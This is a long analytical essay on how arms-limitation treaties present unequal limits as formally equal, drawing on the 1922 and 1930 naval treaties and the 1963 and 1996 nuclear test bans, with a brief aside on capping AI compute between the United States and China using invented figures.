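# Treaty designs that present unequal limits as equal

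## Formal equality and real inequality in arms limits

An arms limitation treaty caps its parties' weapons, and the caps rarely affect them all equally. Some treaties are openly unequal. Article IV of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited total replacement tonnage for capital ships (the largest warships of the day) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3 (FCDO 1924). Others set equal limits but leave the parties differently armed. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), although the forces under that limit had little in common.

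Formal equality means that the treaty text gives the parties the same rights, numbers or rules. Substantive inequality means that the treaty leaves one party with more capability or makes it give up less. Anyone can check formal equality by reading the text, but substantive inequality is open to argument because the parties disagree about what to count. When President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev discussed the 2,400 figure at Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford pointed out that Soviet missiles had greater throw weight, the payload a missile can carry. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed to American bases in Europe and to French and British nuclear weapons, none of which the figure covered. The minutes, in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show that each delegation could regard an equal total as favoring the other side.

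### What a government loses by accepting less

Status cost is what a government loses, at home or abroad, when others see it accept an inferior rank. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, define status as collective beliefs about a state's ranking on valued attributes such as wealth, military power and diplomatic clout. On this definition, a state has status only if others recognize it, so states pursue things that others can see. The three scholars suggest that China may be building aircraft carriers partly because carriers are so expensive. A ratio in a published treaty is just as visible, but it shows that the state has agreed to a lower rank. The political scientist Steven Ward, in workshop proceedings from the National Academies, added that one state's gain in status generally means a loss for others, and that states often pursue status for its own sake.

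Survey experiments give some idea of how the public at home might react to unequal terms. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) asked 2,500 American adults to judge a president's handling of a dispute with Russia over resource-rich Arctic territory, randomly varying the share that the United States obtained. Among the peaceful settlements, approval was 29 percent when the country got nothing, 80 percent when the territory was split evenly, and 66 percent when the country got everything. Respondents also distinguished much more sharply between shares of 30 and 50 percent than between nothing and 30 percent. If publics judge arms limits in the same way, a government gains more from the last step up to equality than from earlier steps.

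That condition is doubtful because the experiment concerned land to which neither side had a clear prior claim, and the psychological research behind it suggests that people tend to think whoever did more to create a good deserves more of it. A state that has already built most of the world's weapons of some type could use that norm to argue against an even split. *More Valuable than Blood and Treasure*, an experiment with 3,658 US citizens, supports the broader point that status matters to voters, since approval fell when a government declined to use force to protect the country's standing. But it tested military intervention, so its results don't directly show how voters would react to a loss of status from a treaty.

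How terms are reached also matters. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, respondents who read that the Russian leader had threatened to settle the matter on the battlefield were harsher on settlements that gave the United States less than half. *Bargaining over Weapons*, a statistical study of twenty arms control negotiations, found that fair procedure was associated with effective outcomes in the ten bilateral cases but not in the ten multilateral ones. The bilateral result depends mostly on about five negotiations.

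A government that accepts a lower limit also has to answer to several audiences for the loss of status. In December 1921 Baron Kato, the head of Japan's delegation at Washington, asked "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people" if Japan accepted 60 percent of the American figure. The American diplomat Robert Pell preserved the passage from the conference minutes in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kato also warned of strong opposition from the navy and army, and the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, replied that military opinion in his country, too, tended to reach Congress and the press.

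Military officers cared a good deal about matching totals in 1974, even though they knew the real balance in detail and might have been expected to care less than voters did. According to an official history at the Reagan Library of the 1970s summits, the Vladivostok accord met the demands of both Congress and the Defense Department for equal aggregates.

The audiences abroad are the rival and third states. A rival may take a public concession as a sign that more will follow. Third states help decide what rank a country has, and their recognition can make signing attractive. Mukherjee's chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) finds that Japan accepted tighter restraints on warship construction, despite a growing American threat in the western Pacific, to keep its place beside Britain and the United States in the "Big Three". The treaty confirmed that Japan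 belonged to this group, even though the ratio lowered its rank within it.

### A rule for acceptance

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Let V be the material value of the deal to a state, S the status cost of signing it, and N the value of having no deal. The state signs if

V − S > N.

Material value covers the benefits in Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's classic definition of arms control, quoted in War on the Rocks: a lower likelihood of war, less violence if war comes, and lower costs of preparing for it. It also covers relative advantage, which *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* lists as one of three purposes of negotiation, along with disarmament and stability. Peczeli (2024) observes that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages. A stronger state may therefore want a limit because it preserves its lead, while the weaker one wants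 it because an unlimited race would leave it further behind.

Suppose that, status aside, a deal is worth 10 more to the weaker state than no deal, in arbitrary units that no government could measure. Under an openly unequal ratio, the state loses 15 in status, so signing would leave it 5 worse off and it refuses. Under an equal ceiling that produces the same forces, the material benefit is still 10 but the state loses only 3 in status, so it comes out 7 ahead and signs.

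With these status costs, wording decides the outcome only when the state's material gain is between 3 and 15. Above 15 the state would sign even the open ratio, and below 3 it would refuse both versions. A text that removed the status cost entirely could rescue a deal with a smaller material gain, but not one that left the state materially worse off than no deal.

Japan's place in the Big Three is only an apparent exception. A treaty that confers status makes S negative, so a government might accept it despite a small material loss. But in that case the status comes from membership, which rewording the limits would not provide.

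The stronger state must also prefer the treaty to no deal, and equal wording can make the treaty less attractive to it. A ratio guarantees its lead for as long as the treaty lasts. An equal ceiling gives the weaker state a legal right to catch up, which the stronger state may or may not expect it to use. If the stronger state values the ratio at 8 above no deal and the equal ceiling at 5 above, it still gains by accepting the ceiling. If it values the ceiling at less than no deal, it will reject the wording that makes the treaty acceptable to the weaker state.

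### The designs

States have used six main designs to bring unequal limits within the reach of this rule.

- An *asymmetric offset* leaves a lower limit in place and compensates the weaker party with a concession in another field. It raises the material value of the deal and gives the government something to show at home, which is why Kato asked for a freeze on American fortifications in the Pacific.
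- One rule for all prohibits the same conduct to every party, such as testing nuclear weapons. It binds unequally because a state that has already learned what it needs from that conduct gives up less by stopping.
- A *disarmament pledge* is a promise by the privileged parties to give up their advantage later. It presents unequal rights as temporary, so that the other parties can sign without accepting a permanent rank.
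- An *equal ceiling* sets one maximum for every party, whatever each holds when the treaty begins, and *freedom to mix* lets each party choose which weapons fill it. Each keeps the forces in which it is strongest, and the differences drop out of the headline number.
- A *self-declared limit* is one that a state announces as its own decision and a treaty then records. The figure may be exactly what the neighbors wanted, but the state appears as its author.
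- Some limits expire or converge: a *sunset clause* ends a limit on a fixed date, and a *converging timetable* gives the parties different deadlines for the same or nearly the same final limit. Either way, a government can defend the inequality as a matter of dates.

The offset works mainly on V and the other designs mainly on S, although real treaties combine them.

The negotiators at Vladivostok knew that equal totals would serve those who had to defend the treaty at home. Brezhnev asked Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, what he thought of unequal levels for the whole period, both in launchers and in MIRVed missiles (missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target). Kissinger said he would personally prefer them on strategic grounds, because the last 200 systems the United States would need to match the Soviet total "would not be very good systems", but that domestic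 politics ruled them out. Ford agreed with him on the substance and explained that political opponents could use a disparity against him and against détente. Gromyko protested that Soviet leaders would face questions at home too. Brezhnev then offered 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, and remarked that both governments "could easily explain this to our peoples".

The same conversation shows when such a design becomes deceptive. Brezhnev had earlier proposed writing 2,400 for both sides into the agreement while Ford promised, in a separate letter, not to build up to that number before the end of 1985. Kissinger called the letter dangerous because it might not bind a later president, especially if Congress had not known about it. Legislators can see what an equal ceiling conceals by looking up each side's forces, but a secret promise hides the actual terms. Its discovery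 would bring back the loss of status that the equal number was meant to prevent, and probably make it worse. Even without a secret promise, voters who hear only the headline number may be misled, and governments have been content to let that happen.

### Three tests

A treaty design works if the parties accept the limit and then stay within it for as long as they promised. A signature shows only that they accepted it. How much the limit hurts a party's status can change after signing, for reasons outside the treaty. According to Mukherjee's chapter, the Japanese saw the US Immigration Act of 1924, which banned Japanese immigration, as a betrayal. In this account, the act convinced many moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal, and it strengthened the opponents of the naval limits.

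Ward's general theory, built on such episodes, is that hardliners gain influence in a rising state when established powers block its claims to status. The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), reviewing it in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, admire the theory, but Bajpai counted fewer than twenty primary sources across all its cases and doubted that they show how deeply the people involved felt the slight.

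The third test is whether formal equality led to later claims. A government that has told its public that a treaty makes it an equal may later demand actual equality, and the other parties can quote a promise of future disarmament to support their demands. Tannenwald, writing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, defines fairness as treating like cases alike and argues that grievances about it shape how states conceive of their interests. Open inequality also produces claims. By Pell's account, an American admiral observed in 1936 that Japan was still holding out for recognition of parity, fourteen years after it had signed a treaty with an openly unequal ratio. Applying the third test therefore means comparing the claims that followed a treaty with those that a plainer text would have provoked.

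### Why the question arises for AI

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Developers train a large model on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and they measure the training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed holding into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same total performance. More compute has generally yielded more capable systems, so it is a natural thing to limit. A cap could apply to a country's total chips, the chips it adds each year, or the FLOP used in any one training run. The United States holds far more compute than China. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States held 10 million H100-equivalents and China held 2 million. A freeze would require China to formally accept a 5:1 disadvantage, which would be hard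 to defend in Beijing. An equal ceiling of 10 million would let China grow fivefold while the United States could add nothing, and an equal ceiling of 2 million would require the United States to give up four-fifths of its compute. Either ceiling would be hard to defend in Washington.

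## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: an open ratio with compensation

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships that none of them could easily afford. Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference on 12 November by proposing that they stop building, scrap their half-built ships and some older ones, and hold their remaining fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. The Five-Power Treaty, which France and Italy also signed, openly stated the resulting tonnages. Japan accepted the lower figure because other parts of the settlement compensated it.

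### Why ten percentage points mattered

Hughes presented the ratio as a description of the fleets as they stood, but the American and Japanese governments each used a baseline that supported the ratio they wanted. In a telegram of November 1921, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes explained that his experts had counted the tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships. By that measure the ratio of American to Japanese strength was nearer to 10:5 than to 10:6, and he called the American offer liberal. The Japanese delegation put existing strength at 100 for the United States, 147 for Britain and 70.5 for Japan, according to Tadashi Nakatani's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

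The tonnage ceilings, 175,000 tons each for France and Italy, limited the fleets as new ships replaced old ones. The treaty also named the ships each navy could keep in the meantime: eighteen capital ships for the United States, twenty-two for Britain and ten for Japan, according to ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). After some agreed exchanges of old ships for new, Japan would have about 57 percent of the American tonnage and a little over half of the British. Japan also abandoned fourteen unfinished or planned capital ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Other rules were the same for every navy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and apart from listed exceptions, nobody could start one for ten years.

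Baron Kato Tomosaburo, who led Japan's delegation, asked for a ratio of 10:10:7. He told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour that Japan had settled on it some time before, with the support of its government and parliament.

The case for 70 percent came from a rule of thumb about attack and defense. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. If the smaller fleet is a fraction r of the larger, the larger fleet's margin is 1/r − 1, which is 43 percent when r is 70 percent and 67 percent when r is 60 percent. Japanese intelligence, which included a confidential war plan obtained in 1920, suggested that the US Navy also thought it needed a superiority of three to two. The historian Sadao Asada, who worked from Japanese naval records, describes the rule in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington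 Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

An attacker with a 50 percent margin faces a defending fleet two-thirds the size of its own. At 70 percent Japan was just above that level, and at 60 percent it was clearly below. (Nakatani writes that the American delegation wanted "dominance of 40 percent", which appears to be the same 10:6 gap measured against the American fleet.) Both navies believed something like this rule, so each thought the ten-point difference might decide a war, although ten percent of the American ceiling of 525,000 tons was only one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The rule was crude, because it ignored the age and speed of ships and assumed that the whole American battle fleet would make the crossing.

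### What Japan received for accepting 60 percent

Kato's main request was a freeze on fortifications. He asked the United States not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima unfortified in return. Hughes first suggested a weaker arrangement, under which either country could fortify after giving notice and the other could then cancel the naval agreement. He later agreed to consider a freeze, provided that it bound all the parties to the Pacific pact then under negotiation and that Japan accepted the rest of the American plan.

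The result was Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they were. They could not build new bases, add coast defenses or expand repair facilities there, though they could replace worn-out equipment. For the United States, the freeze covered its Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and British islands east of longitude 110° east, with exceptions for Australia, New Zealand and the islands near Canada. Singapore lay west of that line, so Britain could still fortify it. For Japan, the freeze covered Formosa, the Pescadores and the smaller island chains around the home islands, but not the home islands themselves.

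The compensation for an openly unequal ratio was a formally equal rule. All three powers accepted the same prohibition, but it most hurt the navy that would have to fight farthest from home. An American fleet heading for Japan would have no developed base west of Hawaii where it could repair damage or take on supplies.

A rough calculation shows how much this could be worth. Suppose that the lack of bases costs the American fleet a share x of its fighting strength by the time it reaches Japanese waters. A Japanese fleet at 60 percent then faces 100(1 − x), and the odds are the same as those for a fleet at 70 percent facing a fully supplied opponent when

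(1 − x)/0.6 = 1/0.7, or x = 1/7.

If the lack of bases reduced American strength by more than about 14 percent, Japan was better off with 60 percent and the freeze than with 70 percent and no freeze. Nobody at the conference is known to have put it this way, but Kato considered the American bases more important to Pacific strategy than the exact fleet ratio.

The United States gave up little by accepting the freeze. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes accepted it because he expected, correctly, that Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The treaty still gave Japan more assurance than a prediction about Congress could, since a later Congress might have funded the bases.

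Kato also wanted to keep the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes's plan would have scrapped. He said that she had already steamed 500 miles and entered commission, and that scrapping her would be very unwelcome to the Japanese public. Hughes warned at a meeting on 12 December that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build", according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Press cables in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* reported a few days later that, under the bargain, Japan would keep the Mutsu and scrap the older Settsu. In an official statement, also in Papers Past, Hughes said that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable. Japan would now have two ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, from which naval architects had learned a good deal.

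The United States and Britain therefore received modern ships too. The United States could complete two more battleships of the West Virginia class and would then scrap two old ones, a net gain of 25,200 tons. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons, which The Spectator (1921) described as considerably smaller than the ones Britain had planned, and would scrap four old ones when the new ships were finished. This reduced British tonnage by 21,500 but made the fleet more modern. Saving one ship for the sake of Japanese opinion thus added four modern battleships to the other two navies, which preserved the ratio but partly undermined the treaty's purpose.

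The Pacific pact, or Four-Power Treaty, is harder to value. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the region and to consult in a crisis. The pact replaced the Anglo-Japanese Alliance of 1902, which the Americans wanted to end. Japan lost its only great-power ally and gained a promise of consultation, which looks like a material loss. Kato nevertheless said that the pact would be "of great assistance" to him at home. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval conferences calls the pact face-saving, and it should probably be counted that way. Under the rule for acceptance, it lowered S, the status cost, but did little for V, the material value.

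### Kato's case and the local balance

Kato Tomosaburo, who had designed Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, was among the first to see that the country couldn't afford it. In 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan was not capable of a building contest with the United States. At Washington he argued that armaments were useless without the industry and trade to support them, and that "avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means" was the essence of national defense. His argument concerns N, the value of having no deal. Without a treaty, Japan could not have kept its share at 60 or 70 percent, because the Americans could have outbuilt it. President Warren Harding had much the same alternative in mind when he told Hughes that the answer would be a race if polite talk failed.

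Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He thought the United States could manage with a small peacetime fleet because it could quickly turn its factories to war production, while Japan needed a large fleet from the start. He also argued that Japan, as a sovereign state, was entitled to 10:10, so 70 percent was already its greatest possible concession and 60 percent amounted to an unequal treaty. He cabled his dissent to Tokyo without telling his chief, Kato Tomosaburo, who had already secured the government's approval and overruled him. On the day Japan accepted, Kato Kanji was heard shouting in tears that "war with America starts now".

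Most later assessments of the military balance support the elder Kato's position. The National Interest article concludes that the freeze gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the inferior ratio. The U.S. Naval Institute history says only that the freeze improved Japan's odds in battle. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer finds that the treaty left neither navy able to wage an offensive war across the ocean. American officers complained at the time that Article XIX crippled their ability to protect the Philippines. Even Japan's navy came to favor the treaty for a while. In 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo judged it advantageous on the whole and noted that Japan had accepted a 60 percent ratio in battleships only in return for the freeze.

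The value of the freeze depended on distance, however, which mattered less as ships improved. The treaty left the navies free to build ships that relied less on bases. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and 10,000-ton cruisers to make up for the missing bases. By late 1929 Japan's Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans, was warning in a study that these cruisers could link American outposts from the Aleutians to Samoa, and that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake". The staff had reason to exaggerate, because it was pressing for more ships of its own.

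### London, 1930: a ratio with a delay

The 1922 treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and it set no total for destroyers or submarines. Competition moved to these classes. At the 1927 Geneva conference, the American admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that a 60 percent ratio was generous, since even 50 percent would practically give them parity in their own waters. Japanese and British delegates worked out a compromise that gave Japan 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7 percent overall. Tokyo rejected it because it fell short of 70 percent, and the conference then collapsed over an Anglo-American dispute about cruisers.

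The Japanese government set three aims for the London conference of 1930: 70 percent of American tonnage in all these classes together, 70 percent in heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches), and 78,000 tons of submarines. The limits it obtained are listed in Article 16 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps). The last column and the totals are calculated from those limits.

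| Class | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan had reached its overall target almost exactly, but only because equality in submarines offset the shortfall in heavy cruisers. Japanese planners cared most about the heavy cruisers, which they regarded almost as capital ships.

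The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo found a way around the shortfall in private talks. The United States kept the right to eighteen heavy cruisers against Japan's twelve, but under Article 18 it would have only fifteen, totaling 150,000 tons, by 1935. If it built the other three as heavy cruisers, it could finish them no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons would therefore equal about 72 percent of the American total in 1935. Each additional American ship would add 10,000 tons, lowering the figure to 68 percent in 1936, 64 in 1937 and 60 in 1938.

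The treaty was to expire on 31 December 1936, so Japan would not fall to 60 percent while it was in force. Japan would enter the next conference, due in 1935, with more than 70 percent. Treaties that present unequal limits as equal usually have a text that is more equal than the forces it produces, but this treaty's text was less equal. The Americans kept 60 percent on paper as a precedent, and Japan's government had to defend at home an inferiority that was still several years away.

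The equal limit on submarines was 52,700 tons, about a third less than the 78,000 tons Japan wanted. Japan planned to use its submarines to wear down the American battle fleet on its way across the Pacific. It needed enough of them for that task, and because they would be hunting battleships, the number of American submarines hardly mattered. Wakatsuki Reijiro, the civilian who headed the delegation, thought parity was an enormous American concession, but his naval advisers thought the limit left Japan too few submarines for its war plan.

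Wakatsuki recommended the compromise because he expected no better terms and feared a ruinous naval race. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it after the emperor told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty. Article 23 left room for the navy's objections. It provided that the parties would meet again in 1935 and that nothing in the treaty would "prejudice the attitude" of any of them at that conference. This reservation applied to every party but was most useful to Japan, which could sign without accepting 60 percent as permanent. In July 1930 Japan's Supreme Military Council put on record that the navy opposed continuing the treaty beyond 1936. The treaty enraged nationalists, and an assassin fatally shot Hamaguchi that November.

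The American side of the bargain was at least open. The printed text of the treaty included the delay to the American cruisers, and the US Senate approved the treaty on the explicit understanding that no secret documents or agreements modified it. A Japanese critic could see what the delay gave Japan and when it would end.

### The failed repairs of 1934 to 1936

Opponents of limitation controlled the Japanese navy by 1934. Kato Tomosaburo had died in 1923, and Osumi Mineo, Navy Minister from 1933, forced out or retired the senior officers who had supported the treaties. The navy now demanded a common upper limit, meaning the same maximum tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that would end the Washington treaty on the last day of 1936.

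A common upper limit, the same ceiling for all three countries, would have greatly changed the balance. At 525,000 tons for capital ships, it would have let Japan, until then held to 315,000, add 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest size, while the United States added none. A lower ceiling would have required the Americans and British to scrap ships. Either way, an American fleet with no margin over Japan's would have had to face it close to Japanese bases. Japan could have chosen not to build up to the limit, but the other governments had no reason to count on that.

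Britain tried to remove the stigma without changing the balance. It suggested dropping the ratio and having each government declare, as its own decision, what it planned to build over the next several years. Consultation beforehand would keep the programs close to the existing proportions. Japan could then have said that it had set its own limit and that no treaty ranked it third. The proportions would stay roughly the same, which appealed to the United States and Britain but did not satisfy the Japanese navy. Japan's delegates held out for the common upper limit and walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936.

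The remaining governments, the United States, Britain and France, signed a treaty in March 1936 that set no ratios or total tonnages. It kept the maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship and lowered the largest permitted gun to 14 inches, with a return to 16 if Japan or Italy declined to accept the change. The parties also agreed to tell one another each year what they intended to build. These rules slowed changes in ship design, and no country lost status by accepting them, but each could still build as many ships as it could pay for. Replacement rules still applied, and a capital ship became "over-age" only after 26 years, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, compared with 20 under the 1922 treaty.

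### Whether the ratio broke the system

The officers who took Japan out of the treaties had always seen the ratio as an insult. Kato Kanji wrote to a colleague in London in February 1930 that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". Japan's demand in 1934 supports the view that he meant it. Japan asked for a common upper limit, which meant a ratio of 100 percent, although the navy's own strategic rule for defending home waters called for only 70.

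The ratio had been public for twelve years when the break came, so it doesn't explain the timing. The actual balance of strength had changed in the meantime. In the 1920s the United States built slowly in the newer classes; Congress once authorized eight heavy cruisers but funded only two. In 1930 Kato Kanji could point out that Japan already had 74 percent of American strength in the classes under discussion and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers. An unequal limit puts the weaker party at little disadvantage while the stronger party stays well below its own limit. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered new cruisers almost as soon as he took office in 1933, and the next year he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships. From then on the actual balance moved toward the treaty ratio, just as the delay in Article 18 was about to run out.

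Japan had damaged the political side of the bargain by invading Manchuria in 1931. In 1936 Britain proposed renewing Article XIX, the fortification freeze, as a separate agreement, and a US State Department memorandum of a meeting on the proposal shows why American officials refused. Norman Davis, who led the discussion, said that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of stability and had got extreme instability instead. The army's representative thought the Philippines indefensible, and the navy's said that the country was certainly not going to fortify Manila. The officials still let the freeze lapse, because it had been a concession and Japan was offering nothing in return. The same discussion suggests that Japan still wanted the freeze. If so, longer-range ships had not made it worthless to Japan, which hoped to keep this compensation after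 abandoning the ratio it was meant to offset.

Japan's institutions also mattered. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving the system was strategically rational for the navy as an institution, and that long-standing defects in civil-military relations let the navy impose its view on the government. If so, a stronger cabinet might have kept Japan in the treaties even with the same ratio and balance of forces.

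Comparing the two attempts at compromise comes closest to separating the effect of wording from that of substance. In 1930 Japan got most of the substance of a 70 percent ratio, though the treaty text gave it a lower number, and its government ratified the treaty despite fierce resistance. Japan rejected the later British proposal, which offered formal equality while roughly keeping the existing balance. The comparison is imperfect because the supporters of limitation had lost control of the navy in between. It still suggests that the open ratio gave the treaty's opponents a lasting grievance, and that by 1934 better wording could no longer have saved an agreement whose material terms were becoming less favorable to Japan.

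## Test bans and the fissile material cut-off: one rule, unequal effects

A ban that applies to everyone can preserve the lead of a state that no longer needs the banned activity, even though, unlike the naval ratio, it does not state any party's rank. The two nuclear test bans did this, and the proposed ban on producing material for bombs would too.

### The 1963 treaty and its exemption

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders (DocsTeach, *Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). The Americans had tested underground since 1957 and the Soviets since 1961. A newcomer could in principle start underground too, but *The Making of the Limited Test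 Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) points out that underground testing was more expensive.

The exemption came out of a long dispute about inspection. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 inspections a year and later considered 8 to 10 enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered two or three but withdrew the offer when the final talks opened in July 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The two governments therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside.

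Although the exemption for underground tests began as a way around inspection, American officials used it to reassure the Senate that the country would stay ahead. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration intended to maintain American "superiority by intensive underground testing programs". His speech is in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a Senate record kept in the agency's files. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara testified that the American lead was already large and still growing. According to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*, he also conceded that the Soviets were ahead in very large bombs and that the treaty would keep the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb. The ban thus preserved a narrow Soviet lead as well as a broad American one, which probably made it easier for both governments to accept.

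The American military was harder to satisfy. In a 1963 memorandum to McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that supporters of a test ban expected it to preserve the country's technological superiority over the Soviet Union. The Chiefs had argued that only vigorous testing in every environment could do that. They endorsed the limited treaty after the White House accepted their conditions, including continued testing. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty was signed. A later essay in The New York Review of Books called the ban a "bonanza for the military" because designers learned to do almost everything underground that they had once done in the open air, including work on multiple warheads and missile defenses.

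### China's objection and the reasons for signing

China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon when its government denounced the treaty on 31 July 1963, before the signing, as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Today's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), a hostile account, quotes the statement. The Chinese government objected that the treaty dealt with testing separately from prohibiting nuclear weapons, and so legalized their manufacture, stockpiling and use by the three powers that had them. It accused those powers of trying to consolidate their monopoly and "bind the hands of all the peace-loving countries".

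The statement also contained a counter-proposal, which Premier Zhou Enlai sent to other heads of government in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). All countries would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones. As first steps, they would dismantle foreign military bases, set up nuclear-free zones, stop transferring weapons and technical data, and end all tests, including underground ones. One zone would cover the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

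Zhou explained the inequality more directly to a visiting Kenyan delegation that September. He said the great powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they had "already gotten the essential data". The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963) also records him counting three American underground tests since the signing.

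China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Pakistan's ambassador that China could not sign because "this treaty is targeted against us", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). He had good reason to think so. Burr and Montford show that Kennedy's officials saw a test ban as the best way to curb China's nuclear program or at least isolate the country, and that they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China went ahead. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported from Moscow that Khrushchev also wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

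The Chinese description of what the treaty left alone was accurate, and President Kennedy had said much the same. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he told Americans that it would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war. The Chinese alternative was less serious as a negotiating offer, since no nuclear power was about to destroy its arsenal. China was also little more than a year from its first test, and signing would have required it to test underground or not at all.

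Kennedy gave four reasons to accept the treaty: it could reduce tension, end the fallout from atmospheric tests, slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in a way that left the United States safer than unrestricted testing would. Fulbright could only infer the Soviet motives. He thought Soviet scientists believed they had reached rough parity in many areas after their 1961 and 1962 tests. He thought the Cuban missile crisis, the quarrel with China and the wish to spend more on consumer goods also mattered.

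More than a hundred states signed the treaty within months. Most had no bomb program to give up, so the treaty brought them cleaner air with almost no military sacrifice. In a United Nations debate that autumn, Iraq's delegate said states had wanted a test ban because of fallout, the spread of weapons and the prospects for wider disarmament talks. Pakistan shared some of China's doubts but told Beijing that staying out would create legal and technical difficulties. It planned to sign while declaring that the treaty would become worthless unless bans on underground testing and proliferation soon followed, which would let it join without endorsing the inequality.

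China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first and said that its aim was to break the nuclear monopoly. It also expressed the status grievance: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Under the rule for acceptance, equal wording could not have persuaded China to sign, because joining the treaty would have left it materially worse off than staying out.

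### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty ended the exemption for underground tests. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars parties from setting off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose. In 1963, China had asked for an end to underground tests, though as a step toward destroying all nuclear weapons. By 1996, the five recognized nuclear powers had very different amounts of testing experience, by the usual counts.

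| State | Tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |

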